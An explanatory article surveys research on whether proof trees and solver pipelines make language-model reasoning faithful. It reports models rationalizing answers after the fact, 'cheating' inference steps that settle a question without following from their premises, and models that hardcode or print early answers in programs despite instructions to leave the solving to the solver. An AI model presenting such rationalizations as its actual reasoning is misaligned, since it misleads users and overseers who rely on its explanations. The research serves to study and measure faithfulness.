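# Do explicit proof trees guarantee faithful reasoning, or do they permit post-hoc rationalization?

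## What a proof tree shows, and what it takes to be the reason for an answer

A proof tree is a diagram of an argument in which premises support intermediate conclusions, which in turn support a final statement called the root. Since about 2020, researchers have used language models to build question-answering systems that display such a tree with the answer at its root. Some designers build the system so that the answer can come only from the tree, and they conclude that the displayed reasoning caused the answer. Critics reply that a model can select an answer first and then pick premises that lead to it. The disagreement matters to anyone who uses the tree to find out why the system gave its answer, for instance to trace an error or contest a decision.

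### A tree for one science question

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first collection of multistep trees of this kind. Three trained annotators, who knew the correct answers to a set of grade-school science questions, combined simple facts until they reached each answer. They spent about 20 minutes on each question. The collection's 1,840 trees contain 5,881 steps, a little over three per tree. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the longest have 17. Dalvi and colleagues' term "entailment tree" means the same as "proof tree", the term used in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022).

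One question in EntailmentBank asks in which layer of the Sun nuclear fusion occurs. The answer is the core, and the tree, lightly reworded, runs as follows:

- Leaf: the Sun is a star.
- Leaf: fusion takes place in a star's core.
- Intermediate conclusion, from those two leaves: fusion takes place in the Sun's core.
- Leaf: the core is one of the Sun's layers.
- Root, from the intermediate conclusion and the last leaf: fusion takes place in the core layer of the Sun.

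The leaves are the premises, which nothing else in the tree supports. A reader who doubts the root can go down the tree and check whether each step follows and whether each leaf is true.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained a model, EntailmentWriter, to build such trees. The model receives a set of sentences and a hypothesis, which is the question and its correct answer rewritten as a single statement. For the question about the Sun, the input would already include the statement that fusion takes place in the core layer. The model writes down which sentences combine, and in what order, to reach the hypothesis. It therefore explains a given answer rather than finding one. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, remark that EntailmentBank "is not a QA dataset". They had to add the answer choices from the original school tests before they could use it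 for question answering (QA).

Even with the answer in the input, the task is hard. EntailmentWriter reproduced the experts' whole tree for 35 percent of the test questions when it received exactly the facts it needed, 26 percent when irrelevant facts were mixed in, and 3 percent when it had to retrieve the facts from the full collection. These scores understate the system's performance, because the same facts can often form more than one good tree. Human raters accepted 58 percent of a sample of 50 trees from the easiest setting. One of the rarer errors was to write the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion and then again as the root. Creswell and Shanahan, who adapted EntailmentWriter to answer questions, noticed a related fault that they call cheating, in which the final step helps with the answer but does not follow from the selected premises.

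Dalvi and colleagues hoped that trees would help people understand and debug a system's reasoning. A tree generated for an answer already given can only partly do this. It can show that the answer follows from known facts, but not how anyone or anything arrived at the answer, since that happened before EntailmentWriter started. The tree also doesn't show how EntailmentWriter got from its input to the tree, a mapping that *METGEN* (2022), a paper on a later tree-building system, describes as "implicit and invisible".

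### Four properties that are easy to run together

Someone who calls displayed reasoning "good" may mean that its steps are valid, that its premises are true, that it is convincing, or that it caused the answer. An argument can have any of these properties and lack another.

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. If we replace "star" with "planet" in the tree above, the premises of the first step become "the Sun is a planet" and "fusion takes place in a planet's core." Both are false, but the step is still valid, and its conclusion, that fusion takes place in the Sun's core, is still true.

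The reverse happens too. In another EntailmentBank tree, the conclusion that Phobos is a moon rests on the premises that Phobos orbits the planet Mars and that moons orbit planets. Every statement is true, and few readers would object. But the last step is not strictly valid, because spacecraft can also orbit planets and the premises don't rule out that Phobos is one. The annotators were still following their instructions. Dalvi and colleagues call a tree valid when the statements directly below each conclusion entail it, but they borrow a relaxed notion of entailment that only requires a conclusion "a person would typically infer". That standard falls somewhere between validity and persuasiveness. A long formal proof can also be valid, with true premises, and persuade nobody because nobody can follow it.

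The remaining property, being the cause, is the one in dispute, and philosophers debated it long before these systems existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* distinguishes a good reason that a person has from the reason for which the person holds the belief. The best-known test case for this distinction was published by the philosopher Keith Lehrer in 1971. A lawyer defends a client whom everyone believes guilty of eight murders. The lawyer believes the client did not commit the eighth because fortune-telling cards, which he trusts completely, say so. He then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of that murder, and he recognizes that it does. But the crimes are so horrible, and the wish to have caught the killer of all eight victims is so strong, that only the cards could make him believe it, and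 the argument alone never could.

Suppose the lawyer now shows the argument to a colleague, who finds that its steps are valid and its premises true, and is persuaded. The colleague would naturally assume that the argument is the lawyer's reason for his belief, but it isn't. The lawyer would still hold the belief without the argument, but would give it up if he lost his faith in the cards. Looking for a cause by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes with it is called an intervention, and Kevin McCain built a theory of reasons on it in 2012.

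Philosophers disagree about what the lawyer's case shows. Lehrer thought that the argument could give the lawyer knowledge even though it did not produce his belief. Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone fixed the belief, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer has knowledge. Marshall Swain took a middle position, that a reason counts if it would have produced the belief had the actual cause been absent. Lehrer's intuition resembles a view in the debate about AI, that a sound proof is equally valuable however the system produced it.

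Causing a belief is also not enough to make something the reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it. Likewise, displayed premises would not be the reason for an answer if they affected it by accident rather than through what they state.

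For AI systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the corresponding distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, terms that researchers still use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

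On their account, nobody can establish faithfulness by having people rate explanations, because such ratings measure plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies what it explains and a determined critic can always find a case where the two diverge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility and also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

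### Reasons first, answer first, or both

Three causal patterns are at issue, and each is a short chain:

- question → reasons → answer
- question → answer → reasons
- question → early answer → reasons → final answer

Displayed reasoning is faithful if the system worked out its answer from those reasons. If the system settled on the answer first and then chose reasons to support it, the reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization. The reasons may still be good, as the lawyer's argument was, but they had no part in producing the answer.

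Researchers have looked for these patterns in ordinary language models. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) set out the possible arrangements of question, written reasoning and answer, and Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the work to newer models in *Correlation or Causation*. The researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with random reasoning, or added a wrong suggestion to the question, and recorded whether accuracy fell. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the result depended on the task. On multiplication, random reasoning cut accuracy from 82 percent to 4 percent, so the answers depended on the written steps. On addition, random reasoning made almost no difference (99.8 percent against 99.4), so the answers barely depended on the steps. A wrong suggestion in the question lowered addition accuracy to 83 percent.

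The addition experiment shows that the answer did not depend on the reasoning. Fu and colleagues interpret this as the model explaining an answer it already had, but the experiment does not quite establish that, because the same result would occur if the question had produced both the answer and the reasoning, with neither influencing the other. They expect language models in general to show "a mixture of reasoning and explaining", though they found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came closer to the chain from question to reasons to answer.

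The mixed pattern, in which an early answer shapes the reasons and the reasons then produce the final answer, is harder to classify. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes it for systems that first select some words from a text and then predict an answer from those words alone. The selecting part can make its own hidden prediction and choose words to suit it, so the order becomes predict, select, predict. A person who sees the selected words cannot tell whether they are a fair summary made before any decision or evidence picked to support a decision already made.

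The same thing could happen with the question about the Sun. Suppose a system has two dozen facts to choose from, and the part that selects facts has already produced the answer "core". It picks three facts that lead to that answer. A separate part, which receives only those three facts, derives the conclusion that fusion takes place in the core. Different facts would have led to a different conclusion, so the premises did cause the final answer. But the early answer determined which premises were selected, and the tree doesn't show that. If the early answer had been wrong, the system might have searched the same facts for premises that led to the wrong layer. Much of the dispute over proof trees is about whether displayed reasoning produced this way should still count as faithful.

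### From chain of thought to a guarantee

The demand for a guarantee grew out of experience with chain of thought, the free-form reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Prompting models to write this text became common in 2022 because it raised their accuracy on problems with several steps. The answer may not depend on the reasoning, even though the reasoning comes first, because a language model can use all the preceding text to produce the next word, including the question. The answer may depend on the reasoning, the question alone, or both. Creswell and Shanahan objected to chain of thought and related methods on this ground, and added that a model writing freely can make up facts to support its answer. Fu and colleagues point to evidence that models sometimes give wrong answers after correct reasoning and right answers after incorrect reasoning.

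If the problem is that the answering part can see the question, one remedy is to give it only the displayed structure. It then has to compute the answer from that structure, which makes the system faithful by construction. Creswell and Shanahan built a system on this principle, but they use "faithful" differently, to describe a system whose computations mirror the definition of logical validity. Their usage combines two of the four properties, validity and being the cause of the answer, although a proof tree can have one without the other.

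A guarantee from design is attractive because nobody has to test each answer separately. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims of interpretability by design need the same testing as any other explanation. Researchers once regarded attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input, as a built-in explanation of what the model was doing, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

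Designers of proof-tree systems hold that if the component that answers receives only the displayed reasoning, that reasoning must have produced the answer. Critics hold that the system can introduce the answer earlier, while choosing the premises, writing the steps or translating the question into logic, so the guarantee covers only the last stage. Others hold that a proof should be judged by checking its premises and steps, however the system found it.

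## The case for a guarantee: inference steps that cannot see the question

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), at Google's DeepMind, built a question-answering system in which the part that draws conclusions never receives the question. Their method, *Selection-Inference*, splits each reasoning step between two parts, both language models. A selector reads the question and a supplied set of statements, called the context, and picks the few statements needed for one step. An inference model reads only those statements and writes down what follows from them. The system then adds the new conclusion to the context and repeats the cycle.

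One of their test questions is what color Greg is. The context includes the statements that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. The selector picks the two statements about Brian, and the inference model concludes that lions are often white. The selector then picks that conclusion and the statement about Greg, and the inference model concludes that Greg is white. If the context had also mentioned a green lion, a reader of the trace (the record of the steps) could see which lion the answer was based on.

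Creswell and colleagues call such a trace "causal" because each step depends on the one before it, and they argue that the system "cannot ignore reasoning when producing the final answer". They contrast it with post-hoc rationalization, by which they mean an explanation that a system writes alongside or after its answer, so the answer doesn't depend on it. Under this narrow definition, a trace would still count as causal if the selector had picked its premises to suit an early answer.

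When the researchers let the selector write freely, it often made up facts, so they restricted it to the sentences in the context and took the one it scored as most likely. With a model of 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the system averaged 59 percent on ten logic tasks. The same model scored 41 percent with chain of thought, and a model 40 times larger scored 44 percent. But this first version ran for a fixed number of steps, always took the last conclusion as the answer, and could not search among alternative traces.

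### What counts as a valid trace

Creswell and Shanahan supplied the missing parts later that year and stated the guarantee more exactly, with four definitions adapted from textbook logic:

- A step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements (the selection) and i is a single statement (the inference).
- A trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C is the context and T is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is connected if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
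- A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection.

The tree about fusion in the Sun's core becomes a valid two-step trace. The selection for the second step includes the inference from the first, that fusion takes place in the Sun's core.

The system enforces connectedness almost completely. The selector writes only labels, such as "sent 3", and a program replaces each label with the sentence from the context. Nothing can enforce the other half of validity, since a language model may always draw a wrong conclusion. The guarantee is therefore that every trace is valid if the inference model makes no logical mistakes. The definitions also apply only to the finished trace and place no condition on why the selector chose its statements.

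### What each part of the system receives

Creswell and Shanahan used two collections of problems, EntailmentBankQA and ProofWriter. EntailmentBankQA is their multiple-choice version of the science questions in EntailmentBank. Task 1 supplies only the facts needed for the correct answer, and Task 2 adds irrelevant ones. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles with facts such as "the cat eats the bald eagle" and rules such as "if someone eats the bald eagle then the bald eagle is not kind". The system must judge whether a statement is true or false, which takes up to five steps.

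One of the science questions is about what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selector picks the statements that a runway is a pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways, and the inference model combines them. The selector then adds the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the inference model outputs the conclusion that congestion at an airport decreases as the number of runways increases.

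With q for the question, one cycle looks like this:

- sₖ = Select(q, Cₖ)
- iₖ = Infer(sₖ)
- Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {iₖ}

The question is an input to Select but not to Infer. It can still affect the inference through the selection, and Creswell and Shanahan claim only that the answer does not depend *directly* on the question.

After each cycle, the question and the latest inference go to another language model, the halter, whose stopping stage outputs whether the question can now be answered. If it can, the halter's matching stage receives the inference and the answer options, without the question, and outputs the option that fits best. In the airport example, that option is "increasing the number of runways at the airport". If the system reaches its step limit before the halter outputs that the question can be answered, it answers "Unknown".

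The selector may choose differently each time it runs, so one question can lead to many traces. The system explores them by beam search, extending several traces at once, scoring the new steps and keeping only the best few. A language model called the value function assigns the scores. Creswell and Shanahan trained it on correct partial traces and on corrupted copies with one premise swapped for a random sentence from the context. A step counted as correct only if it followed logically and was on the reference path to the answer, so the correct examples did not include valid steps that led elsewhere.

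| Part | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Question with any options, context, earlier inferences | Labels of the statements for the next step |
| Inference model | Selected statements only | One inference |
| Halter, stopping stage | Question with options, latest inference | Whether to stop |
| Halter, matching stage | Latest inference, options | One option |
| Halter for ProofWriter | Question, latest inference | True, False or Unknown |
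| Value function | Question, context, trace so far | A score for the latest step |

Only the inference model and the matching stage work without the question. For ProofWriter there is no separate matching stage, and the halter, which gives the answer, receives the question and the inference together. It needs the question because the same proof can call for opposite answers. From the fact and rule quoted above, the system derived that the bald eagle is not kind. It correctly answered "True" when the question stated this and "False" when the question stated that the bald eagle is kind. Creswell and Shanahan argue that seeing the question does no harm here because every ProofWriter statement also appears in a negated version, so a halter that used the question alone would be right only half the time.

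The training supports their case too. They trained each part separately on single steps or partial traces, and never trained the whole system to get final answers right. If they had, the selector might have learned to signal an answer through its choice of sentences. It may still do this to some extent, because it was trained for science questions on EntailmentBank trees, whose annotators knew the correct answer when they chose the premises.

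### Accuracy and invented facts

Creswell and Shanahan compared their system with three models of the same size that receive the question throughout. The first writes a whole proof and then an answer. The second writes only the proof, and the halter produces the answer. The third is EntailmentWriter, which they trained to add an answer after its tree. All figures are percentages. The last two columns give the share of problems in which a system used facts that were not in the context.

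| System | ProofWriter accuracy | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy | Invented facts, Task 1 | Invented facts, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference with search | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection-Inference without search | 78.3 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole proof, then halter, with search | 85.4 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 18 | 40 |
| Whole proof and answer | 65.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 | 10 | 60 |
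| EntailmentWriter and answer | 53.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 3 | 0 |

Hiding the question from the inference model lowered accuracy only slightly. The proof-writing model with the same halter and search scored three points higher on Task 2, but it invented facts in 40 percent of those problems. On ProofWriter, none of the systems invented facts in more than 4 percent of problems. Search helped most with long proofs, raising accuracy on five-step ProofWriter puzzles from 38 to 63 percent. A value function trained only on science questions worked almost as well on ProofWriter as one trained on ProofWriter itself, so it had probably learned something general about good steps rather than the answers to particular puzzles.

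Even with a perfect proof, the halter chose the wrong option for 11 percent of the science questions. In one case the trace correctly concluded that wave energy and tidal energy are both renewable, but the halter chose the option that said only that wave energy is. The halter can also use information that isn't in the trace. For a question about what type of air mass forms over the ocean near the equator, the trace ended with the conclusion that an air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm. The halter correctly chose "moist and warm" over "dry and warm". The last inference doesn't mention moisture, so the halter must have got "moist" from the word "ocean" and what the model had learned in training.

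### Cheating, and a way around the barrier

EntailmentWriter shows what can happen when the part that draws conclusions receives the question. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the statement to judge was that the dog does not chase the dog. EntailmentWriter's last step combined the rule that nice things chase the cow with the statement that the dog chases the cow, and concluded that the dog does not chase the dog. This conclusion settles the question but doesn't follow from the premises. Creswell and Shanahan call this cheating. They argue that their inference model can't do it because it isn't given the question.

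The system's published traces show that the selector can sometimes leak the question to the inference model. In one puzzle, the system had to determine whether Gary is smart. The context included the fact that Gary is kind and a rule that anyone red and kind is smart. The selector passed on the rule and listed the fact twice. The inference model concluded that Gary is smart, though no step had established that he is red. The answer was correct, but a proper proof takes five steps. The inference model had no access to the question, but the selector did, and it supplied a rule whose conclusion was the statement being tested. The inference model only had to complete that rule.

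The value function gave the Gary trace a very low score, but three of the ten highest-scoring ProofWriter traces contain a similar mistake. In one, the rule is that if something is green and needs the mouse, then the mouse eats the cow. The selected facts are that the dog is green and that the bald eagle needs the mouse, so nothing in the selection meets both conditions. All three traces end in the correct answer. Creswell and Shanahan report that the inference model was right at least 99.9 percent of the time on ProofWriter when given correct selections, so the figure doesn't cover cases where the selector leaves out a premise.

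### Two tests with altered contexts

If the system reasons from its context, its accuracy should fall sharply when the context is useless. Creswell and Shanahan tested this in two ways, both without search. They first gave each Task 1 science question the context of a different problem. Selection-Inference's accuracy fell from 72.4 to 9.4 percent. The accuracy of the model that writes a proof and an answer fell from 64.6 to 30.0 percent, and EntailmentWriter's fell from 50.0 to 23.0 percent.

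They read the higher scores of the other two models as a sign of cheating or chance, but chance alone may explain them. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same questions, confirms that each has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Selection-Inference scored well below that only because it can answer "Unknown", which the other two models could not. If its remaining answers were no better than guesses, it must have abstained on about 62 percent of the questions. The difference between 9.4 percent and the other scores therefore comes partly from the halter, not from hiding the question. The fall from 72.4 percent is better evidence that the system depends on its context.

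The test on ProofWriter removed the facts and kept the rules, which made a valid proof impossible. The scores of the two comparison models changed little. The model that writes a proof and an answer scored 61.2 percent, about four points lower than before, and EntailmentWriter scored 53.4 percent, almost the same as before. Their answers mostly did not come from reasoning from the facts. Selection-Inference fell from 78.3 to 29.5 percent, mainly because it answered "Unknown" in 69.7 percent of cases, which is the right response when the facts are missing.

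But the same figures raise a problem for the guarantee. If the system abstained on 69.7 percent of the true-or-false puzzles, it answered 30.3 percent. It was right on 29.5 percent of all the puzzles, or about 97 percent of those it answered. It didn't have the facts, so the proofs behind those answers can't have been valid.

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a rival system, describes two shortcuts in ProofWriter that could explain this. When a puzzle needs at least one step and a rule's conclusion is identical to the statement to be judged, the statement is true 98.9 percent of the time. If the selector picks such a rule and the inference model completes it as in the Gary case, the answer will usually be right whether or not the rule's conditions hold. Also, statements that contain the word "not" are mostly false and the others are mostly true, so a halter that looked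 only for that word would be right much more than half the time. That weakens the argument that the question is harmless to the ProofWriter halter. Kazemi and colleagues believe that the modules of Selection-Inference are "impervious" to such patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the 97 percent.

The tests show that the system's answers depend on its context, and the design ensures that this dependence runs through the trace, apart from what the halter adds. Neither test shows whether the selector guessed an answer first and then chose premises to support it. If it did, accuracy would still have fallen as it did when the context came from another problem, because that context would contain no premises to support the guess. To check, researchers would have to keep the context fixed, change the guess, for example by hinting at an answer in the question, and see whether the selected premises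 changed. The tests also left out the value function, which receives the question and helps determine which traces are kept in the more accurate version of the system.

How much an early guess at the answer could matter depends on the problem. In a ProofWriter puzzle with consistent facts and rules, a statement and its negation can't both have valid proofs. A guess might affect which proof the system finds, but the system could reach the wrong conclusion only through an invalid step. A guess could have more influence on the science questions, because they have four options, Task 2 adds irrelevant facts, and the steps need only be inferences that a person would typically make.

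### Limits of the system, and later tests

Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every step is correct. They also assume that the system is given a context containing the answer, which is unlikely in most real settings. All the results for their system come from 7-billion-parameter models, which were far from the largest even in 2022.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the missing test, but with a different design. An Anthropic model broke each question into subquestions and answered each one in a separate context that left out the original question. When the researchers added misleading cues to the input, such as an answer suggested by the user, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 points for ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy fell by 16 points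 when the model answered the subquestions in one shared context, so the benefit came from separating the contexts, not from using subquestions.

Separation also made the model's answers depend more on its reasoning. Mistakes that the researchers inserted into the subanswers changed the final answer far more often than mistakes inserted into a chain of thought. Accuracy fell by about four points. The cues still had some effect, and they could enter in two places, because the model saw the whole question when it wrote the subquestions and again when it gave the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the model could still disregard subanswers that didn't fit its bias.

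Other researchers have run the original Selection-Inference method on larger models, by prompting and without the later halter and search, with mediocre results. Kazemi and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and found that the system often repeated the same inferences. In five-step ProofWriter puzzles where it had missed an existing proof, its five inferences were all different only 29 percent of the time. He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, checked proofs by hand and counted a proof as correct only if every step that led to the answer was valid. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Selection-Inference produced correct proofs for 70.4 percent of problems, slightly fewer than chain of thought at 72.0 percent. Neither group tested whether the answers depended on the traces. But their results suggest that with stronger models, hiding the question from the inference model no longer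 yields more valid proofs by itself. The method's remaining advantage is that the answer has to come from the proof.

LogicTree, the system that He and Roy propose instead, keeps the separate inference step but changes how premises reach it. It starts from one fact, and a language model picks the rules that the fact could satisfy. The inference model then checks whether the fact meets all of a rule's conditions. If some are missing, the system looks for facts that supply them and abandons the rule if it finds none. That check is meant to stop steps like the one about Gary. The system uses the statement to be judged mainly in two ways. Conventional software decides which facts and rules to try first by how much their wording overlaps with the statement, and a language model compares each new conclusion with it.

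This leaves a language model's early answer much less room to influence the choice of premises. With GPT-4o, the system produced correct proofs for 95.6 percent of the problems, all of which were logic puzzles with every fact and rule written out in advance. For the science questions, where the steps are looser, the most accurate successor does use the candidate answers to choose premises, however. Hong and colleagues reached 91.5 percent on Task 1 and 78.2 percent on Task 2 with much smaller models by giving the part that picks premises each candidate answer in turn.

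## The case for a guarantee: a solver that computes the answer

In Selection-Inference, language models draw the conclusions and pick the answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used a deterministic solver program for both steps.

Their system has two stages. In the first, translation, a language model reads the question and writes a reasoning chain that mixes sub-questions in English with lines of code or logic. In the second, problem solving, the solver runs the code, and its output is the answer. With q for the question, c for the chain and a for the answer:

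- c = Translate(q)
- a = Solve(c)

The solver never receives q, so the system is faithful by construction. Unlike the halter, the solver also has no knowledge from training to fill gaps with. Arithmetic problems go to a Python interpreter, robot tasks to a planner, and questions that combine several facts to an engine for the logic language Datalog.

### Which lines the solver computes

One of the worked examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The language model splits this into three sub-questions: what the density of a pear is, what the density of water is, and whether the first is greater than the second. It then writes the Datalog for each. Lightly simplified, the program and its result are:

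| Line | Origin |
|---|---|
| The density of a pear is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter. | The model asserts it |
| The density of water is 1 gram per cubic centimeter. | The model asserts it |
| Rule: the answer is yes if the pear's density is greater than the water's. | The model asserts it |
| 0.6 is not greater than 1. | The solver computes it |
| The answer is no. | The solver computes it |

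The solver compares two numbers and applies a rule, all three of which come from the language model's memory. If the model had written 1.2 for the pear, the solver would have answered yes, and the chain would have been just as faithful. A reader can look up the densities, which a bare answer wouldn't show, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether they are correct.

In other tasks, the model adds fewer claims of its own. In a math word problem, most of the numbers come from the question and Python does the arithmetic. For puzzles about family relationships, the researchers gave the solver rules such as "a daughter's son is a grandson", and the model only had to translate the story.

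The model can still translate a problem badly. One problem says that Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 if he eats donuts, and asks how far apart the two weights will be after five weeks. The right answer is 15 pounds, but the model's program didn't give the loss and the gain opposite signs, and the solver ran it anyway. Lyu and colleagues argue that users could repair many such failures, because 49 of the 100 math errors the team inspected came from a wrong sub-question, which is in plain English and easy to edit.

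### Logic-LM and its condition

*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for logic problems. A language model translates the problem, a solver solves it, and an interpreter (either fixed rules or another language model) turns the result into an answer. The formalization specifies the problem, and the solver determines how to solve it. In a puzzle about five books on a shelf, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book, where each variable is a position from 1 to 5. The solver then searches for an arrangement that fits all the constraints.

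Pan and colleagues guarantee that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". They need this condition because they promise that the answer follows from the original problem. A weaker guarantee, that the displayed formalization produced the answer, would not need it, because a solver computes its answer from the formalization whether or not the formalization is correct.

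Logic-LM cannot check that the condition holds. When a formalization fails to run, the system returns the solver's error message to the model and asks for a correction, but a formalization can run and still misstate the problem. In one case, GPT-4 mixed up "above" and "below" and wrote the wrong inequality. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, corrections prompted by error messages raised the share of GPT-4's formalizations that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 percent. Accuracy among those that ran barely changed, from 80.4 to 79.9 percent.

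The guarantee also fails when the solver returns no answer, because Logic-LM then falls back on chain of thought. On questions from the American law school admission test, only 32.6 percent of GPT-4's formalizations ran before correction, so about two thirds of the answers in that comparison came from chain of thought.

### Removing the solver

The best evidence that the solver does real work is an experiment in which Lyu and colleagues took it away. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, wrote the same kind of chain as before but then had to state the answer itself. Accuracy changed as follows:

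| Task | Change without the solver, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | −50.8 |
| Date Understanding (working out a date) | −22.9 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | −19.4 |
| SayCan (plans for a kitchen robot) | +2.9 |

On GSM8K this left Codex at about 21 percent, hardly better than the 19.7 percent it scored with no reasoning at all. It could write a correct program but usually couldn't tell what the program would output. This is also evidence that Codex didn't know the right answer before it wrote the program. If it had, it should have been able to state the answer afterwards, and for most of these problems it couldn't.

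SayCan is different because the answer is a list of actions, each corresponding to one line of the chain, so Codex could copy the answer directly from the plan. Lyu and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the result. The other is that the task is easy. The robot has only three kinds of action, and every version of the system scored around 90 percent. The first explanation matters more for the guarantee. The guarantee is identical on all four tasks, but on SayCan the model has already written the answer before the solver starts, so the solver only changes its format.

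### A program with one line

Taken to its limit, this gives a program with a single line. For the pear question it would be:

- answer = "no"

The solver runs the line and returns "no". The formal guarantee holds because the solver computed this answer from the displayed chain alone. The program would even pass an intervention, because changing "no" to "yes" changes the answer, but it contains no reason why a pear floats. The guarantee rules out a mismatch between the displayed program and the answer, but it doesn't establish how the model came to write that program.

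Lyu and colleagues partly concede this. They conclude that their method guarantees "a faithful explanation of how the model arrives at the answer", but list as a limitation that the translation stage is "still opaque". Both statements can be true only if the explanation covers only what happens after the chain is generated.

Models sometimes write such programs. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) includes one that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote when asked to plan a 16-day trip to Bucharest, Lyon and Porto. In the program's comments, the model works out that the flights must fall on days 7 and 13. The code then stores those two numbers and prints the finished itinerary without searching.

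*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is in 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the program. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but they did some of the solver's work in 85 percent of the traces and reached a complete answer in 77 percent. The conclusion suggested by the GSM8K experiment on Codex therefore doesn't apply to these models, which often write down an answer before they start the program.

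According to a language model judge that the researchers checked against human labels, 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took something from the answer in the trace. The rest searched for the answer again. Of the 163, 88 had some decisions fixed in advance, 28 had a search arranged to arrive at the early answer, and 47 only printed it. One model on one task produced 40 of those 47.

When the early answer was wrong, 32 percent of the 84 programs that searched independently still reached the correct answer, while none of the 19 that printed the early answer did. But 37 of the 84 gave the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread the problem once and carried the mistake into both, or the early answer may have shaped the program in ways the judge missed. Scoring only the final output would not have shown that programs were printing early answers, since all 26 that printed a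 correct one passed.

One of two remedies for the one-line program is to hide the values. The researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The model then lacked the values it needed to solve the problem itself, and the amount of solving in its traces fell by 97 percent with no loss of accuracy. This works for scheduling problems, where the values can be separated from the structure, but not for questions such as whether a pear sinks, which can't be asked without mentioning the pear.

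The other remedy restricts what the model may write as a premise. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, fix the set of rules in advance and reject any proposed fact of a kind that appears in a rule's conclusion. With a fixed rule about density and sinking, the model could submit a density for the pear, but only the solver could add the statement that the pear sinks, by applying the rule. Li and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model proposes, but the model can still submit a false density.

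### Translating compared with answering directly

In 2023 the guarantee did not seem to reduce accuracy. Lyu and colleagues' system beat chain of thought on nine of ten tasks, and they saw a "strong synergy" between faithfulness and accuracy. It did worse only on StrategyQA, which includes the pear question, scoring 63.0 percent against 73.2 for chain of thought. Many of its failures there were syntax errors, because Codex had seen little Datalog in training.

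Newer models write better code, but they also reason better without a solver, and recent comparisons are mixed. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on several kinds of problem. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a contract clause entails or contradicts a given statement. Li and colleagues wrote legal questions that need two to four steps, some with a missing link in the chain. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The "without solver" column gives the best non-solver method for Li and colleagues and one standard method for the others.

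| Comparison | Task | Model | Without solver | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Wang | EntailmentBank science facts | GPT-4o | 81.8 | 27.4 |
| He and Wang | Math with large numbers | GPT-4o | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| He and Wang | Hard logic-grid puzzles | GPT-4o | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Contract clauses | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 74.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Contract clauses | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 45.3 |
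| Li and colleagues | Multistep legal questions | K3 | 87.9 | 98.8 |

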